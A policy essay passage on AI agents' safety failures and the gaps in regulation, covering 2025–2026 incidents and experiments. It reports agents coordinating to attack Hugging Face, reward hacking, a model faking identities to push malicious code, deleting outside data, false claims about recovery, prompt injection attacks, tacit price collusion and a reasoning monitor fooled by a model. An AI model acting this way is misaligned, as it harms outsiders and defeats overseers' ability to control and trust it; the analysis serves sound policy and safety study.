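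Model quality may matter more when agents deal with one another. Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain as buyers and sellers, and found that people who relied on weaker models would lose money to those with stronger ones. A three-month gap could therefore be expensive for someone buying a used car, even if it makes no difference to someone booking a table.

Open weights and shared protocols also don't give agents access to a store that blocks them. A homemade agent that runs on its owner's computer may have a stronger legal position than a Dot, because the Ninth Circuit protected that setup. But Amazon can block it as easily as it blocked Muse. Meta is large enough to negotiate terms with Amazon, and the two are already business partners, but a programmer with an open-weight model has nothing to offer Amazon in return for access.

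Amazon can turn away Muse's users, but a small shop may need them. If many of the shop's customers use two or three agents, the makers of those agents will be able to set terms for the shop, much as Google can for a newspaper that depends on Google's advertisers.

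## 2025 and 2026: what agents did, and which safety problems the policy texts leave out

In the summer of 2026, several organizations found AI agents in their systems that no customer had sent and that the agents' developers hadn't meant to send.

Those incidents and a number of experiments point to five safety problems. Agents take actions nobody asked for, and they follow instructions that strangers have hidden in web pages and emails. Some failures appear only when many agents interact. Agents can harm outsiders while their makers are still testing them, and they can do damage that nobody can undo. Internet policy in the 1990s mostly assumed that a person had chosen each action online, so it offers little help with these problems.

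### Actions nobody asked for

In 2026, OpenAI measured how well its unreleased models could hack. One test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a secret code. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer meant to keep the agent from affecting anything outside it. OpenAI ran the test with weaker safeguards than its public products have, to see what the models could do.

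OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the company's account. In May and June, agents in training began leaving one another messages on a shared internal service, and some reached the internet. OpenAI rebuilt the service in early July, but the people in charge of the repair didn't know about the message board. By July 8 the agents had a new one. From July 10 they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in search of answers to their test. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data, with no person directing the individual steps.

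Researchers from METR, which studies the risks of AI models, and Redwood Research investigated with OpenAI's permission. METR (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later took part in the attack.

The way developers train agents is probably part of the cause. In reinforcement learning, software scores each attempt at a task, and training makes high-scoring behavior more common. If an agent earns a high score by cheating, which researchers call reward hacking, training makes cheating more common too. OpenAI found that complex cheating had increased during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

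The test made matters worse because it included 198 tasks that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Those tasks made up 22% of the 898 on the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents already had the right code, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because they had read online that the grader also checked how an agent found the code. OpenAI's grader made no such check, so the effort could not have raised their scores.

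The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a UN body of 40 experts, studied the incident in September. Its *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* treats the incident as one of the clearest real-world warnings yet of how capable agents could come to pursue goals that conflict with what people want. The panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*, defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an AI system. The panel doesn't estimate how likely a severe case is, saying only that stopping these agents doesn't prove people could stop more capable ones.

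The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident that month. According to its *Incident Report*, AISI ran hacking challenges 122 times on seven models. It had deliberately left internet access open and turned off the developers' filters against hacking.

| Model | Runs | Runs with actions outside the test | Actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
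| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty."

The table probably overstates how often this would happen elsewhere. In some runs AISI had set up the task wrongly, so the agent concluded that no permitted solution existed. The runs also weren't independent, because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. But some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training, which teaches them to act as people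 intend, needed that instruction.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the scenario without real targets to test whether the model attacked because it believed everything was simulated. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people were simulated, but the reasons it gave were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks.

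Milder versions appear outside hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude models submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions to get data that required a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious and their impact minimal. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), one case was a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

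The closest precedent from the early internet is the Morris worm of 1988, which did far more damage than its author expected. But Robert Morris wrote it to spread to other people's computers, and a court could convict him for that, whereas nobody at OpenAI instructed an agent to enter Hugging Face.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model may act on any text it reads, so attackers can hide instructions for an agent in web pages, emails, or the tool descriptions that MCP servers send. Training teaches the model to give priority to instructions from its owner and developer, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

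Suppose someone asks an agent to compare hotels, and one review contains an instruction for any AI reading it to forward its owner's emails to a stranger. In 2023, Kai Greshake and colleagues described this attack, called indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in the text it reads.

Andy Zou and colleagues reported in 2025 on a public competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 60,000 times, or about 3.3% of the time. That sounds reassuring until one considers repeated attempts. If each has the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is:

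1 − (1 − 0.033)ⁿ

That gives about 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they can succeed more often than the formula predicts. In the competition, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts.

Defenses have improved. In August 2025, Anthropic tried 123 attacks on an agent that operates a web browser. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without new safeguards and 11.2% with them. By November 2025, attacks on a newer Anthropic model succeeded about 1% of the time, even with a stronger attacker, but Anthropic said this was still a meaningful risk. If ten thousand agents read the same poisoned page, a 1% success rate would affect about a hundred owners.

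Developers' own figures also deserve some suspicion. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defenses, adapting their methods to each one. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses, although for most of them, the designers had reported attack success rates near zero.

The best-known flaw in a widely used product came to light in June 2025, when the security firm Aim Security showed that one email could make Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, leak a company's private data without anyone clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers were affected. AI systems can also be the attackers. In AISI's test, Mythos 5 planted instructions where it reasoned that other AI systems might find and follow them.

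Hostile content isn't new, since computer viruses traveled in email attachments in the 1990s. Engineers could usually repair the program that a virus abused, as they did with the worm. Nobody has a comparable repair for language models, and OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved. The law of the 1990s also leaves a gap. If an anonymous user posted the false hotel review, Section 230 would probably protect the website that carried it, leaving the agent's owner with nobody to sue except the developer.

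### Failures that need many agents

If a thousand diners' agents each hold four restaurant tables, they cause problems even though none of them malfunctions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond and colleagues, 2025) sorts such problems into three kinds. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can end up in conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude.

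Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested whether AI agents would collude in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first published in 2024. They ran a simulated market for 300 rounds with two GPT-4 agents, each setting prices for one of two rival sellers. Each agent could see past prices, its own sales and profits, and its own notes from earlier rounds. The agents could not message each other.

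Each seller paid $1 per unit, in the simplest version, and the share of customers who bought from seller 1 depended on both prices, p₁ and p₂:

share = e^(4(2 − p₁)) / (1 + e^(4(2 − p₁)) + e^(4(2 − p₂)))

If the sellers compete, the price settles at about $1.47, where neither can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both would charge about $1.92. The formula gives these profits for every 100 potential customers:

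| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Customers who buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 | $22 | $22 | 94 |
| Both charge $1.92 | $34 | $34 | 73 |
| Seller 1 charges $1.65, seller 2 charges $1.92 | $41 | $20 | 84 |

Both sellers are better off at $1.92 than at $1.47, though each can gain for a round by undercutting the other. That temptation normally protects customers, but here the agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level and kept them there.

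The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both told the agent to maximize its owner's long-run profit, and neither suggested cooperating with the rival. One warned against actions that would undermine profitability, while the other pointed out that a lower price usually sells more. Prices rose above the competitive level under both, but they came closer to the monopoly price under the profitability warning. Agents given that warning also mentioned the danger of a price war more often in their notes. A shopkeeper who wrote either instruction would not know that it affected prices.

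Collusion is easy in a market with two sellers, steady demand and no newcomers, and GPT-4 is now an old model. But there is similar evidence from real markets. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. Where two stations competed, margins rose only if both had adopted the software.

American antitrust law bans agreements to fix prices, and two agents that never communicate may not have made one. In the nearest case from the 1990s, the Justice Department accused eight airlines in 1992 of using a shared computer system for fares to signal to one another. The last of them settled in 1994. That case differed because people at the airlines had chosen the fares and the signals, so the government had someone to accuse.

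The Hugging Face incident was a cascade, in which one agent's discovery or mistake spreads to others. Agents shared login details and divided up the work. Some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began collecting access that might help the group. OpenAI describes an agent that paused before running unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems because those systems were outside its task. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board, with a six-minute deadline. A safeguard that works on each agent separately can fail when agents give one another orders.

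This doesn't happen every time. Anthropic reported four incidents in its own tests and found no coordination between agents in any of them.

### Harm before there is a product

To learn whether a model could help criminals, a developer has to switch off its safeguards and give it a hard task. The least restrained version of the model therefore runs before the developer has decided whether to sell it. If the sandbox fails to contain the model, people who have never heard of it can get hurt.

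This is what went wrong in the four incidents at Anthropic. All of them took place in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. The instructions told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. The models involved did quite different things:

- **Mythos 5** published a malicious software package on the public site from which most Python programs are installed. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to get into a security company's database.
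- **Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, downloaded its user data in bulk and deleted records.
- **An internal research model** broke into other organizations' accounts but stopped when it realized that they were real. When Anthropic re-ran the exercise from earlier points, the model went on attacking in most cases, so the company considers the good outcome partly luck.
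- **An early version of Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems after it was unable to abandon its task.

In 1997, the White House expected customers to punish online sellers for bad conduct. Hugging Face couldn't take its business elsewhere after an OpenAI model attacked it, because it had never bought that model. OpenAI didn't plan to release the model.

European law has a similar gap. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a model reaches the market, but it doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions. It is unclear whether a laboratory test that accidentally reaches the real world counts as real-world testing. California's Senate Bill 53 does better in one respect, because it requires the largest developers to send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally.

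There is a good reason not to restrict such tests too tightly. AISI turned off the filters to learn what a capable attacker could do with the model, which governments need to know before release. AISI chose a narrower response. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is building monitoring that can block an action while the test is running.

### Harm that nobody can undo

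Online shopping developed around payments that customers could reverse. Since the 1970s, US law has capped a cardholder's losses from theft at $50, so people could risk entering a card number on an unfamiliar website. Digital currency payments through a protocol such as x402 lack these protections unless someone builds them.

Agents can also delete data. In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a software company, wiped the investor Jason Lemkin's live database, although he had told it to change nothing. It then told him that he couldn't recover the data, but fortunately he did. What happened to the records that Opus 4.7 deleted matters more, because their owner had no part in the test and hadn't agreed to its risks.

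How much damage becomes permanent depends on how soon somebody notices.

| Incident | Agents began to act | The organization running them noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's test | July 25, 2026 | July 28 | 3 days |
| Attack on Hugging Face | July 10, 2026 | July 20 | 10 days |
| Anthropic's Opus 4.6 test | January 2026 | August 2026 | About 7 months |

The agents gained control of several groups of Hugging Face's machines within a day of first running code on its servers. The quickest binding rule against any of the internet harms examined earlier took two years. Legislatures and customers could not have reacted in time to any of these incidents, and even a court order would have come after the damage.

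Anthropic found its fourth incident partly by chance. Its first search covered about 141,000 test records but missed some from tests with internet access. Staff noticed the gap in August while gathering records to share with METR, and found the incident when they scanned the missing records. Anthropic then screened roughly 481 million records, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious. A company that wasn't preparing for an outside investigation might never have looked at the missing records, leaving its victims to work out who had attacked them.

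Some harms of the early internet were also permanent, since nobody can take back private data once it has leaked. This is a reason to doubt the White House's 1997 plan to watch how companies behaved and reconsider later, even for the problem the plan was meant to solve. Waiting is a better policy for harms that people can repair, such as a misleading privacy statement or an unfair fee.

### What the policy texts name

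Critics of the innovation-first view say it leaves these problems out. The table shows whether four texts address them: the Clinton administration's Framework, Cruz's framework with the SANDBOX Act, the Accord that six companies signed in September 2026, and *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (October 2026), by NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

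| Problem | 1997 Framework | Cruz, 2025 | Accord, 2026 | NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions nobody asked for | Absent | Absent | Named; the company must check | Named; the developer should prevent and report them |
| Hidden instructions | Absent | Absent | Absent | Named in a footnote, then set aside |
| Failures among many agents | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly; limits contact between a developer's own agents |
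| Harm during testing | Absent | Absent | Named; the company must check | Named; includes contact with those affected |
| Harm that nobody can undo | Absent | Absent | Absent | Partly; drills and fast shutdown |

The first column is a fair criticism of anyone who proposes to copy the Framework now, but not of the people who wrote it, because they couldn't have foreseen agents like these.

Cruz's framework aims to promote growth, free speech, a single national set of rules, action against people who use AI for crime, and human dignity. It covers misuse, such as scams, but not an agent that does harm while trying to complete its owner's task. The SANDBOX Act would require a company to describe foreseeable risks only if it asks for a waiver. Cruz published both ten months before the Hugging Face incident. Researchers had already described prompt injection and collusion between pricing agents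 when he did, so the early date explains only part of the omission.

The Accord addresses unrequested actions and covers training as well as release. But it treats each company's models separately, so it doesn't cover cases involving agents from different makers. It also doesn't require companies to tell victims anything.

The ten voluntary practices from NIST, NSA and CISA are the most thorough of the four, and they respond closely to what went wrong over the summer. They ask developers to state the limits of a task clearly, which AISI hadn't done, to restrict network access to an approved list, and to keep agents to approved ways of communicating. Developers should also expect agents to find and use weaknesses often, and should give outsiders a way to report trouble. The document counts near misses as well as incidents, and its examples include hacking, payments, messages to strangers and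 control of physical equipment.

The document's main weakness is its definition of an incident as a significant action that neither the operator nor an "adversarial source" told the agent to take. According to a footnote, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, so prompt injection can't be the main cause of an incident. This is partly reasonable, because security teams already have procedures for outside attacks. But a customer whose agent emptied a bank account is harmed either way, and a developer that treats the loss as an ordinary attack may decide that the reporting practices don't apply.

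It is also hard to decide whether an agent counts as an adversarial source when it posts "GO" and another agent attacks. If it does count, an attack by hundreds of agents could fall outside the definition that the three agencies wrote to cover it.

The charge that policy texts leave out these safety problems is accurate for the texts politicians use to argue for light rules, but only partly accurate for the Accord. It isn't accurate for the government as a whole, because federal agencies know about the problems and have written sensible advice about most of them, though companies are free to ignore it.

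### What developers disclose

The 2025 AI Agent Index, which Leon Staufer and colleagues published in February 2026, examined what the makers of 30 prominent agents had told the public. The researchers found no results from the maker's own safety tests for 25 of the agents, and nothing about testing by outsiders for 23. Of the 13 agents that could do the most without supervision, only four had any published safety tests of the agent itself rather than the model inside it.

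A rise in published safety tests wouldn't prove much by itself. Privacy statements spread quickly after 1998 without much change in what websites did with people's data. Published tests could be equally shallow unless somebody checks what they measured.

The index came out before the summer's incidents, and the largest developers have since disclosed much more. OpenAI published a technical report and let METR and Redwood Research study its records. Anthropic released the full record of the Mythos 5 incident and agreed to an eight-week investigation by METR. Platformer, a technology newsletter, points out that OpenAI was not legally required to publish in such detail.

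California's reporting law wouldn't necessarily have required it, either. Senate Bill 53 counts a loss of control as a reportable incident if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A break-in that exposes data but injures nobody may fit neither category.

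Anthropic's reports show why outside investigators matter. In July, it wrote that its models had apparently attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation. In September, it withdrew that explanation after finding that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that it was not in a simulation. It said it had relied too heavily on what the model wrote about its own beliefs. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself, but if it had published nothing after July, outsiders would have gone on believing the first, more comforting explanation.

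### The reply that existing law is enough

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object to how these incidents are described. In their view, the system at OpenAI did what the company built it to do. OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, left them no legitimate way to reach it and enforced few rules, so harmful shortcuts were the logical result. They argue that describing agents as cheating or sacrificing themselves for the group shifts blame from the company to its software and makes the software sound impressive. They say that liability for corporate misconduct already gives governments enough grounds to act.

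They are right that people made the decisions that mattered. OpenAI chose a test with 198 tasks that its models had never solved, and one of its teams had noticed the message board in late May. But the claim that nothing was wrong with the model doesn't fit the evidence. When Anthropic ran several of its models through a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The setup was the same, so the difference must come from the models, and a company can be to blame for its model as well as its sandbox.

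People who favor light rules also argue that the law already forbids hacking, fraud and carelessness, whatever tool someone uses. But these laws are hard to apply to actions nobody requested. The federal hacking law punishes people who intentionally access a computer, and no person intended to access Hugging Face's computers. Fraud also requires intent. Negligence doesn't, so it is the most promising of the three, but the victim has to identify who caused the harm and prove that they fell short of a standard of care that courts haven't yet defined for agents.

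The very largest harms raise a different difficulty, which the UN panel also mentions. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year and would cost the public $100 billion. The expected harm is $100 million a year. If the developer could pay at most $5 billion before going bankrupt, its expected bill is only $5 million:

0.001 × $5 billion = $5 million

A safeguard that costs $20 million a year would then be well worth the money for the public but not for the developer. Lawsuits can't correct this, even if the courts work well.

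The record so far gives little support to the view that existing law is sufficient. By early December 2026, none of the summer's incidents appears to have led to a fine or court judgment. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, more than four months after the two companies first disclosed the incidents. American regulators have penalized AI companies mainly for false advertising. The FTC, for example, made DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer," pay $193,000. But legal cases are slow. A jury convicted Morris more than a year after his worm spread, so it is too early to conclude that the courts have failed.

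Evidence, some of it from Anthropic, supports the argument that early rules could freeze bad designs. Many researchers have recommended monitoring the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, and making this compulsory would have been natural in 2025. When Anthropic later ran such a monitor on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor missed it because the model's written reasoning persuaded the monitor that the targets were simulated. Monitors that watched for dangerous actions and blocked them did catch it. A law that required monitoring of reasoning might have led companies to neglect monitoring of actions.

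As with California's reporting duties, that objection has little force against a duty to tell Hugging Face that OpenAI's agents had been in its systems, or to keep the records that investigators need. The harder problem is that a candid report can become evidence against the company that wrote it. OpenAI's account of what its staff noticed in May would help anyone suing the company, so its lawyers will have reason to make the next report less candid.

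American aviation has dealt with the same problem since the 1970s. Pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a program run by NASA can generally avoid a penalty, unless they committed a crime or caused an accident. A similar arrangement for AI developers would protect honest reports of near misses while still letting victims sue over real damage. It would need a law, because no company can make promises on behalf of prosecutors or another company's victims.
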